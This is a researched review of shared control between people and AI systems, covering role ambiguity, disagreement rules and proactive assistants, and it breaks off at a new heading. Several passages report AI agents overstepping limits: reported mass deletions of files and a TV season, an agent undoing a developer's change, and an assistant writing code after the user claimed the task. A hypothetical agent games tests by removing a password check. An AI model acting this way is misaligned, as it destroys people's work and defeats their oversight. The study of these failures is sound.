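# Unclear control in human-AI collaboration: role ambiguity, control conflicts, overload, disengagement and over-reliance

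## Shared control and five ways it fails

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system contribute to the same task. They share control when each can start, direct or decide part of what happens. Researchers study shared control in human-computer interaction and in the older field of human factors, which developed around the study of aircraft, power plants and other machines that people operate. Shared control matters more now that AI systems carry out long series of actions instead of only answering questions, because they can do things that nobody wanted or noticed.

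A developer who runs a web shop, for instance, may ask a coding agent to repair the login page. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as editing files, to reach a goal that someone has given it. This one reads the code, changes four files, runs some tests and writes a summary, while the developer edits one of the same files by hand. It may be unclear who decides whether the agent's change stays, whether the agent may change files that nobody mentioned, and who checks that it ran the right tests. The developer may assume one set of rules while the agent's settings follow another, and the mismatch can go unnoticed until something breaks.

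### Control and its parts

Control is the power to start, direct and decide what happens in a shared task. This definition is close to the one in *MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025), a review of 172 papers from before the end of 2024, mainly on creative work such as drawing, music and storytelling. *MOSAAIC* splits control into autonomy (freedom to choose how to act without approval of each step), initiative (acting or speaking without being asked) and authority (the right to make a final decision). Each can lie with the person, with the AI or somewhere in between, so the paper represents control as a cube, with full human control at one corner and full AI control at the opposite one.

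Initiative, autonomy and authority are treated separately because different parties can hold them. Suppose the developer asks for the login repair, the agent picks the files and the method, and nothing enters the live shop until the developer accepts it. The developer then has the initiative and the authority, and the agent has most of the autonomy. If the agent points out, unasked, that the payment page has the same fault, and the developer writes the fix, the agent has only the initiative. If the developer asks for a repair but lets the agent publish it directly, the agent has the authority, because its decision stands. Issak and colleagues give mixed cases from the arts: a drawing program that keeps offering ideas the artist can ignore, and a storytelling program that waits for a prompt and then writes a story the user cannot adjust.

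They also coded six existing systems. Two of the researchers each worked from published descriptions, then resolved their disagreements. Reframer, a drawing tool, was human-controlled on all three counts. LuminAI, a virtual dance partner, and Shimon, a robot that improvises on the marimba, shared all three with their human partners. ChatGPT, as a writing aid, had shared autonomy, human initiative and human authority, because it chooses how to answer but responds only when prompted, and the user decides what to keep. The six were a convenience sample, and the coding reflects how the systems work, which may differ from what their users believed. The ChatGPT entry also describes a chatbot. A coding agent that works for an hour between messages has much more autonomy, and proactive coding assistants also take the initiative.

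Researchers don't use "agency" and "control" consistently. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers, uses "agency" for intentionally starting an action and the experience of directing it, and "control" for the concrete means, such as commands and settings. Its account of who holds decision-making authority is still consistent with the one given here, and it adds two useful questions, whether the allocation is fixed in advance or shifts during the work, and how fine-grained it is. For example, the developer may have full say over whether the login page gets repaired but none over which software library the agent installs to do it. Among the 106 papers that described a system in enough detail to classify, Zhang and colleagues counted 34 systems that only reacted to the user, 33 that worked alongside the user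 and only 9 that took independent initiative. Their search ended in August 2024, so this literature has little on AI that acts unasked.

### The five failures

Role ambiguity is uncertainty about which tasks, decisions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the AI. In the web shop, the developer sees that the agent ran the login tests and assumes that it ran the payment tests too. But the agent's instructions left the payment tests to the developer, so nobody runs them. Zhang and colleagues list the AI's often ambiguous role in teams as one obstacle to trust.

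A control conflict occurs when a person and an AI act against each other, or disagree with no settled rule for who prevails. For example, a developer restores an old version of a file, and the agent, still working towards its goal, changes it back. Issak and colleagues cite a case from game design in which users grew frustrated when an AI with more authority overrode their intentions. The problem may have been that the AI had too much authority, rather than that anyone was unsure who had it.

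Cognitive overload happens when a person has more to read, remember, check or decide than they can handle well. For example, an agent might return forty changed files, a long explanation and a dozen permission requests to a developer who has a meeting in ten minutes.

Disengagement is loss of attention or effort by a person who still has to take part or supervise. For example, a developer stops reading an agent's progress messages after an uneventful week. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a possible real case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. This counts as disengagement only if someone was supposed to be watching the agent; otherwise, role ambiguity describes it better.

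Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, or letting it settle a question the person was meant to judge. Suppose the agent reports that it fixed the login fault by removing a password check. The tests pass and the explanation reads well, so the developer accepts the change. It is also over-reliance if the developer was meant to judge how long the shop keeps customers' data but simply adopts the agent's figure, even if the figure is sensible. (Rejecting the AI when it is right is under-reliance.) Unlike disengagement, over-reliance can happen to an attentive person. The developer may read every line of the password change and still be persuaded.

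### How one failure leads to another

Suppose the agent's dozen requests become fifty. The developer reads the first few carefully, skims the next few and approves the rest without reading them. The log records fifty human decisions, although the developer made few of them deliberately. Overload has led to over-reliance, and the longer nothing bad happens, the less reason the developer has to check.

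*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) maps such links using studies from healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields. Checking outputs, reading explanations and overseeing several agents all take effort, which pushes people towards mental shortcuts and so towards automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Unclear responsibility encourages people to give it up altogether. Remedies can add to the same problems. Detailed explanations, meant to help people judge the AI, give them more to read and may strengthen automation bias. Cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they see or accept AI advice, may increase workload and frustration.

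The proposed links are plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues write that their strength and direction remain largely untested. Direction matters in practice. If the developer stopped reading because there were too many requests, fewer requests should help. If the developer stopped because they already trusted the agent, fewer requests would only remove checks.

### Where the subject comes from

Most of these concerns predate modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks. The main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

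Both are harder than they look. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and it is usually needed when something has already gone wrong, so the operator has to be better than average just after a long period without practice. The operator also needs a feel for the current state of the process, which operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get. As for monitoring, vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Finally, if a plant uses a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, then checking in real time that it decides correctly is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for the person.

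Bainbridge also reported a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She also described an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

None of this evidence came from varying how clearly people knew who was in control. The vigilance studies concerned attention over time, Ephrath's concerned the presence of computer aid, and the rest is argument and anecdote. The half-hour figure also applies poorly to a coding agent, which produces a steady stream of text, while a plant display hardly changes. The point about checking in real time applies much better. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes an incident in which the coding agent Claude Code allegedly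 deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 460 a second, which is too fast for anyone to supervise by watching.

### Why a single scale hides authority

Engineers had meanwhile begun to describe the division of work between people and computers as a series of levels. The best-known version, in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts alone. Near the middle, the computer acts only if the person approves at one level, and acts unless the person objects in time at the next. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then separated four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a coding agent might read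 every file unprompted but choose nothing without the developer. Parasuraman and his colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing it.

Recent papers still rank autonomy on a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists that scale beside another in which the AI rises from consultant to collaborator and beyond. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where developers limit AI autonomy, uses five levels ordered by who decides and who acts, and gives the fair reason that assigning one level to each task makes very different tasks comparable.

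That convenience has a drawback. Suppose two agents each edit the web shop's files for an hour without asking a question. One works on a copy, and the developer decides what enters the live shop. The other writes straight into the live shop. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, so the two agents look the same during that hour. But the developer has authority over the live shop in the first case, and the agent has it in the second.

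A ladder can also group separate things together. When the user moves from collaborator to consultant on Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent takes over more of the planning, but the user may also lose the means to take over directly or edit the output freely, even if they wanted only the first change. On the second-highest level in *You Shall Not Pass!*, the AI decides and acts by default, and the developer keeps an optional veto. This level covers both a developer who reads every change and one who is away while the AI works.

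Some recent frameworks address this. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds its five levels from four separate dimensions of authority, but the levels still form a ladder. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) has separate scales for whether a person must approve an action and for what the agent can reach. Reversibility belongs on the second scale, because approving a deletion does not make it easier to undo. More fundamentally, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems at all.

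### What different studies can show

Evidence on shared control comes from several kinds of research. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found 133 studies with human participants published between 2007 and 2024, including laboratory studies, field deployments and interviews. For each study, it matters whether the researchers varied the clarity of control, only measured it, or left readers to infer it.

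A controlled experiment can show causes. A researcher could randomly choose half of a group of developers to receive a written rule about who runs the payment tests, give the other half no rule, and count the payment faults that go undetected. The rule would then be the likely explanation for any difference. But an experiment supports conclusions only about what it varied. If it varied how often the agent asks for permission, it would provide evidence about permission requests, and any conclusion about clarity would be a guess. Ahmed and colleagues add that the field relies on short laboratory studies, which miss slow effects such as fading skill.

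Usage logs show what people did in their own work, often over many sessions, such as how many requests they approved, how quickly, and how often they interrupted, but not why. An approval after one second suggests that nobody read the request, unless the developer had already read the change in another window. Developers also choose whether to let an agent run freely, so those who do may differ from the others in experience or in the tasks they hand over. Interviews can supply what the logs lack, such as whether the developer believed that the agent would stop and ask. They are a good way to find failures that no one had thought to count, but a poor way to estimate how common those failures are.

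*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 papers on artistic systems and reports more satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership where users had high control. This finding concerns the amount of control, and a developer can have a lot of control without knowing where it ends. The review also leaves out software development.

The reviews of 172 and 134 papers catalogue designs and reported problems. Of the papers Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 98 contributed a design and 62 used qualitative research, the most common method. Issak and colleagues leave open how best to distribute control in a given system. Neither review compares teams with clear control to teams without it, so the confusion and frustration they record could come from unclear control, weak AI or users' inexperience with the tool.

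## Deciding who decides: role ambiguity and disagreement

One way to prevent role ambiguity is to list the decisions in a task before it starts and to name, for each one, who proposes, who decides, who acts and who answers for the result. Proposing is a matter of initiative, and deciding is a matter of authority. Answering for the result means explaining the decision afterwards and dealing with the consequences, which falls to a person or an organisation even when an AI made the choice. For the login repair in the web shop, with a lead developer who is responsible for the live site, the list might look like this:

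| Decision | Proposes | Decides | Acts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to repair, and what counts as repaired | Developer | Developer | Agent | Developer |
| Which login files to change, and how | Agent | Agent | Agent | Developer |
| Whether to change any other files | Agent | Developer | Agent | Developer |
| Whether to add a software library | Agent | Developer | Agent | Developer |
| Whether the payment page still works | Developer | Developer | Developer runs the tests | Developer |
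| Whether the change enters the live shop | Developer | Lead developer | Developer | Lead developer |

Writing the list exposes tasks that nobody has been assigned. The payment tests that nobody ran in the earlier example now have a row, so somebody has to put a name in it. The list also shows where one party makes the decisions and another is accountable for the result, as with the login files. This can work if the developer can inspect and undo the agent's changes. Otherwise the developer is accountable for something they could not influence.

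A single role name cannot replace the list, because the developer's role changes with the decision. On Feng and colleagues' scale from operator to observer, the developer would be an observer when the agent picks login files, an approver when it requests a new library, and an operator for the payment tests.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) suggests assigning roles by a task's risk and complexity, which is one way to fill in the "decides" column. An AI would do simple, low-risk work alone, and people would oversee it on routine but risky work. Where work is both complex and risky, people would lead and the AI would criticise their decisions. This is a reasonable starting point, but the framework is conceptual, with no new experiment, and one part of it is inconsistent. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that leaving the AI out altogether is never justified,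 yet they cite an analysis of healthcare by Dai and Singh in which leaving it out sometimes gave better outcomes for patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty was highest.

### Who decides what in coding sessions

The largest body of evidence on how people divide decisions with a coding agent is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

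In a typical login repair, the developer would choose the goal and the agent would choose the files. But the agent would still make about 30% of the planning decisions, which can include what counts as done. If the agent decides that a repair is finished once the login tests pass, it and the developer may both overlook payments. The line between planning and execution also doesn't separate important decisions from unimportant ones. Deleting a database would count as execution because it is a choice of command.

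Claude did more work between prompts when it made more of the decisions. It took about ten actions per prompt on average, but about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. It also took more actions per prompt for users who seemed expert in the subject of the task, about 12 compared with five for novices. Sessions by users rated intermediate or higher reached success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, 28 to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

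People who know a subject may be able to hand over more of the execution safely, but part of the link could come from the method. Both ratings came from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user.

A more basic limit for role ambiguity is that Anthropic neither varied nor measured how clear the roles were. If Claude chose a software library, the classifier attributed the choice to Claude, whether the developer had delegated it, overlooked it or would have objected to it.

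### When roles stay open

People may say that an AI has one role and then treat it as if it had another. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, call this gap relational dissonance. They held three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers. Each participant used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise fictional interviews and draft two research questions. The team then compared the chat logs with surveys, group discussions and pictures that participants had chosen to represent AI.

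Most participants tried to stay in charge. Seven were mainly "directors", who gave orders, and seven were "trainers", who corrected and shaped the answers. The rest were partners, students or passive consumers. Participants did not keep to one role, and could go from giving orders to deferring like a student within minutes. One described AI as a car they were driving, but their chat log included praise such as "Excellent work!" Another asked ChatGPT to act as a qualitative researcher. It behaved like a specialist until the participant challenged its analysis, then deferred.

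A prompt like "you are an experienced researcher" therefore does little to settle roles, because it affects how the system writes but doesn't specify who decides which interpretation goes into the paper. It is harder to tell whether anyone in the workshops was confused about that, since people can thank a chatbot and still know who is in charge. One analyst interpreted the individual sessions and another the group discussions. Gulay and colleagues do not regard dissonance as an error or a problem to fix, and they did not vary the clarity of roles or test whether the shifts made the work worse.

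When clinicians and AI make a diagnosis together, it can be unclear who is accountable for it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes this problem among healthcare professionals in Danish hospitals who used AI to interpret medical images. Clinicians often responded by making their own assessment before consulting the AI, so that they still felt in charge.

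The researchers saw four ways of dividing work between clinicians and AI. The two might read a scan separately, the AI might prompt the clinician to look again, or each might contribute information the other lacked. In the fourth, the AI made the decision and the clinician carried it out. This is often a sensible way to sort urgent cases from others, but it can leave clinicians accountable for decisions they did not fully shape, the same mismatch as in the row about login files. The researchers recommend defining when and how clinicians may override the system, and matching responsibility to who actually has the power to decide. Both recommendations are sensible, but the article gives no sample size or description of methods, and readers have to infer any effect of unclear roles from how clinicians behaved.

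The order of work also affects whether people feel the result is theirs. Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues, in *Between the Spark and the System* (2026), asked 400 people to play a journalist and write a short article about either pineapple on pizza or the teacher shortage. Half wrote the article themselves and could then have an AI revise it. The other half gave the AI a title, keywords and a length, then edited its draft. People who wrote first felt more ownership of the article, and those who felt more ownership identified more strongly with the creative role.

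This experiment varied who wrote the first draft, and therefore how much of the work the person did. It did not vary how clear the roles were, because the instructions told everyone what the AI would do. Its result is a good reason to let people write first when authorship matters to them. But feeling like the author is different from being accountable for the text. An editor who publishes a machine's draft under their own name is responsible for its mistakes, even if the text doesn't feel like theirs.

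None of these studies varied how well people knew their roles, though *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its system, the AI runs the project and calls on the person when it needs a judgement, a preference or a permission. Before the study, each participant filled in a questionnaire about their abilities, information and authority, including which decisions needed their approval. All 32 participants tried both this system and, for comparison, an ordinary chat in which the user led and the AI helped. Half of them planned trips and half wrote story outlines.

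The AI-led version produced more accurate travel plans (87% against 73%), and independent raters more often preferred its stories. Participants also rated it higher for clarifying responsibilities and permissions (5.7 against 3.7). Mental effort fell clearly for stories, but the drop for travel was not statistically significant.

Clearer authority may have contributed to these results, but the AI also broke the task into steps, kept track of progress and asked questions at the right moments. Tang and colleagues changed all of these at once, so the experiment cannot show how much clarity mattered by itself. A test of clarity alone would keep the same party in the lead, asking the same questions, and vary only whether people were told who decides what. Some participants also felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, which suggests that people can know their role and still have little influence.

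### Settling a disagreement

Even when roles are assigned, there must be a rule for what happens when the person and the AI reach different conclusions. Without one, people often ignore the AI, as Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) note from older research on automation in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*. They theorize that the kind of conflict depends on how people see the AI. If people see it as a tool, they argue about evidence and method. For example, two parties who weigh the signs of a phishing email differently can compare their weights and compromise. If people see it as a teammate, the conflict may be about status or about what happened, and compromise may be impossible. A developer and an agent could compromise on how long to keep login records, but not on whether a fault lies in the login code or in the database.

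Matthews and colleagues describe an experiment of their own in which letting a robot argue its case reduced people's trust and willingness to compromise. Participants assessed threats in simulated city scenes with a robot that disagreed with them most of the time. Some could ask the robot to justify itself, and some also heard "inner speech", a spoken version of its reasoning. Others received only a single explanatory message or a statement of good intentions. The researchers had expected the conversation to increase trust and compromise. They suspect that participants saw the talking robot as an obstructive teammate, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The experiment varied how the robot communicated, while the person always made the final assessment.

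*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses an invented case to examine who should prevail when a doctor and an AI system disagree. A 75-year-old with a history of internal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor recommends no treatment and close monitoring. The patient is worried about bleeding. Either the doctor or the AI could prevail, or a second doctor could decide.

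Giving the person the final say is quick, guards against errors by the AI and makes it clear who is responsible. It also fits the European Union's AI Act, under which the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. But guidelines tend to say that people should overrule an AI "when necessary" without specifying when that is, and people can overrule a machine that is right. Pozzi and colleagues cite the accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them, and that physicians do not know how to respond when it does. Formal authority also does not guarantee independent judgement. In one trial,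 analysts kept formal authority but still followed the agent (see the section on over-reliance).

The case for letting the AI prevail is that it is accurate and that its training may draw on the opinions of many experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims about accuracy in medicine are often inflated, that a system may miss what the patient told the doctor, and that the doctor still has to give the patient reasons. These objections are strong against general deference, but weaker against letting the AI prevail in a few set cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could require a discussion but not make a diagnosis, and the researchers found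 this better than conventional reading.

Bringing in a second doctor lets the two doctors exchange reasons and share responsibility. It also takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and the second doctor may recommend yet another treatment.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put numbers on this option. In their scheme, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose that people are right with probability h, that the AI is right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The chance of a correct decision is then

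ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker sides with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker sides with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the scheme is right about 83% of the time.

Berger and colleagues compared the tie-break scheme with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. The scheme was more accurate in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points overall. People who received advice tended to stick to their first judgement. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker chose the AI's answer 71% of the time.

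The scheme was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. People who received wrong advice that conflicted with their own judgement rejected it 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, since people and AI tended to make the same mistakes. The scheme was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. That makes it attractive where all errors are about equally serious, and much less so where the AI's errors are rare but disastrous.

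Berger and colleagues paired judgements that people had already made alone, so nobody in these datasets worked as a tie-breaker. People might judge differently if they knew that two others had disagreed. The decisions were yes-or-no choices, unlike most coding work. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. The comparison varied the procedure for reaching a decision and kept everyone's role fixed.

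Pozzi and colleagues prefer not to settle every disagreement by asking who has authority. The doctor might instead treat the AI's recommendation as a reason to think again and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. This is good advice, but the doctor still decides, so in practice the person prevails but must reconsider first. They also make the useful point that the person and the AI can agree on a wrong answer. With the probabilities used above, this would happen in 6% of cases, and under the tie-break scheme nobody would recheck them.

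The web shop could use different rules for different decisions. The developer might have the final say on ordinary code, while a security warning from the agent would delay a release until the lead developer had looked at it.

### Sharing every case or dividing the cases

All these rules assume that the person and the AI judge the same case. The alternative is to give some cases entirely to the AI and others entirely to people. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) made an influential argument for doing so in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They treated the combined judgement of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

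The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, and their diagnoses got better when those predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading. Both came partly from the same X-ray, so the radiologists counted some of the evidence twice. In their model, giving the AI too little weight would only reduce the benefit of its help, but double counting can make a radiologist do worse than with no help. They calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the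 AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

The experiment varied the information radiologists had but not their roles. The recommended division was calculated from the results, not tested in a clinic, and the AI was a 2019 system. Broader evidence is consistent with the recommendation, however. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them led to losses where the AI was stronger and gains where people were stronger.

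In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report more recent evidence from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

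Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI was not much worse on that measure, but not whether it was better. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

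The good results in the trial, where a radiologist with AI help read every mammogram, do not necessarily contradict the X-ray experiment, because the two studies differed in AI system, disease and procedure. In the trial, the AI decided how many people would read each image, without needing anyone's agreement, and radiologists did the reading. Because this division was fixed in advance, nobody had to decide case by case whether to ask a colleague. Whether that helped can only be inferred, because Gommers and colleagues compared two procedures with equally fixed roles and introduced the sorting and the marks together.

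A software update can also change the effect of a fixed rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the software version from the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the trial's rule, a hospital that installed the update would send more of these cancers to a second radiologist. This change is welcome, but another update could lead the hospital to send fewer. The list of decisions therefore needs another row for who may update the AI and who checks the rule afterwards.

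## Deciding when the AI may act without being asked

A list of decisions shows who proposes, decides and acts, but not when the AI may speak up or start work by itself. While repairing the login page, the web shop's agent might notice a fault on the payment page, a password left in a settings file and a variable with a misleading name. It could fix each of these, mention it, ask about it or leave it alone. Researchers use the term "proactive assistant" for an AI system that offers help or makes changes on its own initiative. Such an assistant can get the timing wrong by making a good suggestion at a bad moment, or get the scope wrong by doing something nobody wanted.

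### When help is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the decision to step in as a bet on what the user wants. Its example is LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

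Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Let B be the benefit of giving wanted help, compared with doing nothing, and C the cost of giving unwanted help, again compared with doing nothing. If the AI acts, the user gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore better than waiting, on average, when

pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + B).

Suppose an unwanted suggestion wastes 2 minutes of the developer's time and a wanted one saves 1 minute. The AI should then make a suggestion only if the chance that the developer wants it is above 2/3, or 67%. If a wanted suggestion saves 4 minutes, the threshold falls to 2/6, or 33%, so it can be worth offering help that the developer will usually turn down. Making suggestions easier to dismiss also lowers the threshold. If dismissing an unwanted suggestion takes only 15 seconds, the threshold is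 20% even when a wanted one saves just 1 minute.

The threshold for acting without being asked changes during the day. Horvitz points out that it rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry and may lose more if the system fails to help.

Asking first is a third option. Assume, for simplicity, that a question takes the user q minutes to answer, and that the AI then does exactly what they want. Asking is better than staying silent when p is above q/B, and acting at once is better than asking when p is above 1 − q/C. If a question takes half a minute, C is 2 minutes and B is 4 minutes, the AI should stay silent below 12.5%, ask between 12.5% and 75%, and act without asking above 75%.

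The upper threshold, above which the agent acts without asking, depends on how much damage a wrong action would do. If the developer would need an hour to undo a mistaken deletion, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. The benefit does not affect this threshold, because the user gets the help whether or not the agent asks first.

Horvitz describes a design and a working system but doesn't test whether people got more done with it. Several users let LookOut record how long they read a message before opening the calendar. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. The formula cannot help an AI that misjudges p. LookOut had to guess only whether somebody wanted to make an appointment, which is easier than guessing what a programmer wants from a coding agent.

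### An assistant that interrupts programmers

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a proactive programming assistant called Codellaborator on GPT-4. They had 18 computer science students use three versions of it. Each student wrote three small programs, such as an event scheduler and a budget tracker, with up to 30 minutes for each. One version responded only to messages and code comments. Another also sent messages and changed code unprompted. The full version did the same, but it also showed the AI's activity with a moving cursor and a label such as "Writing code...", and it attached conversations to the lines of code they concerned.

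The researchers logged 398 unprompted interventions. Participants took up 53.3% of them, for example by using the AI's code or answering its message. Another 12.1% disrupted their work, meaning that participants stopped to look, found the intervention unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. Participants ignored or did not notice the remaining 34.7%. Because replying to a message was enough to count as taking up an intervention, the 53.3% may include interventions that did not help.

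On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated disruption at 1.56 for the version without initiative, 4.61 for the version with it, and 3.78 for the version with visible presence and context. Both proactive versions were clearly more disruptive than the first. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, although the abstract says that presence and context "alleviated disruptions". The improvement may still be real, since some participants described the visible version as easier to follow and a study of 18 people can easily miss a real difference. But the cursor, the label and the attached conversations were all added at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

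The study varied the AI's initiative and its visibility, and it measured how well participants felt they knew what the AI was doing, which is close to clarity of control. They rated their awareness at 6.56 when the AI had no initiative, 4.17 when it did, and 5.44 with the visible version. Only the drop from 6.56 to 4.17 was statistically significant. An AI that acts unasked can therefore leave people less sure of what it is doing, even when they know that it may act.

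The claim that proactive help made programmers more efficient also needs qualifying. Participants spent about 19 seconds taking in each response from the proactive versions, compared with 34.5 seconds when they had to ask. But they took about the same time to finish their programs in all three conditions, just under 17 minutes on average, and completed 50 of the 54 tasks. The proactive versions may have sent shorter messages, and more of them, which would reduce the time spent on each response without saving time overall.

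### Why some moments were wrong

Codellaborator used six rules to decide when to intervene, based on research into interruptions and on existing tools. Participants engaged with 73% of the interventions triggered by pasting in several lines of code and 67% of those triggered by running the program. Both events mark the end of a step, and running the program also produces output to discuss. Finishing a block of code marks the end of a step too, but participants ignored about half of the 107 interventions it triggered. Many of those messages only acknowledged the new code and asked whether the participant needed anything else.

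Codellaborator offered help after 30 seconds without typing or cursor movement, on the theory that an idle programmer has attention to spare. This rule failed, as participants said they were usually thinking hard at such moments and preferred to ask for help themselves once they had failed to solve the problem. The assistant also treated a selection held for 15 seconds as a sign of interest, but some participants highlight code out of habit, to keep their eyes on it. Participants engaged with 69% of the interventions that followed a comment, though one said that comments were notes to self, not instructions to an AI.

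Pu and colleagues conclude that people want less initiative from the AI while they write planned code. The interviews support this better than the counts of disruptions do. About 33% of disruptions came during that stage, but so did 38% of all interactions, so an interaction then was no more likely than average to disrupt. Debugging was a better time for help, with 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. Three participants welcomed help after an error, but two feared that it would introduce more errors.

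Asking who should do a task protects a person's authority only if the AI acts on the answer. One participant described a conflict over an import statement, a line that loads existing code into a program. The assistant asked which of them should write it, and the participant offered to. The assistant then said it would write the line itself, and did. The participant's answer had settled who would do the task, but the assistant acted against it.

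The assistant gave users priority by cancelling its pending actions when they began a message, but it kept working while they typed code so that both could work in parallel. One participant found the lines between turns "a little bit blurred". The assistant was also instructed to make clear whether it was acting or waiting for approval. Participants liked being able to stop it, but the instruction made it ask them to confirm trivial things, such as the name of a variable.

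Current agents write far better code than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so more of their suggestions are worth having. This raises p but does not solve the problem of timing, because writing better code does not help an agent judge whether a silent programmer is stuck or thinking. A badly timed action may even do more harm now, since an agent can change twenty files in the time Codellaborator took to add a comment.

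### Letting the user set the trigger

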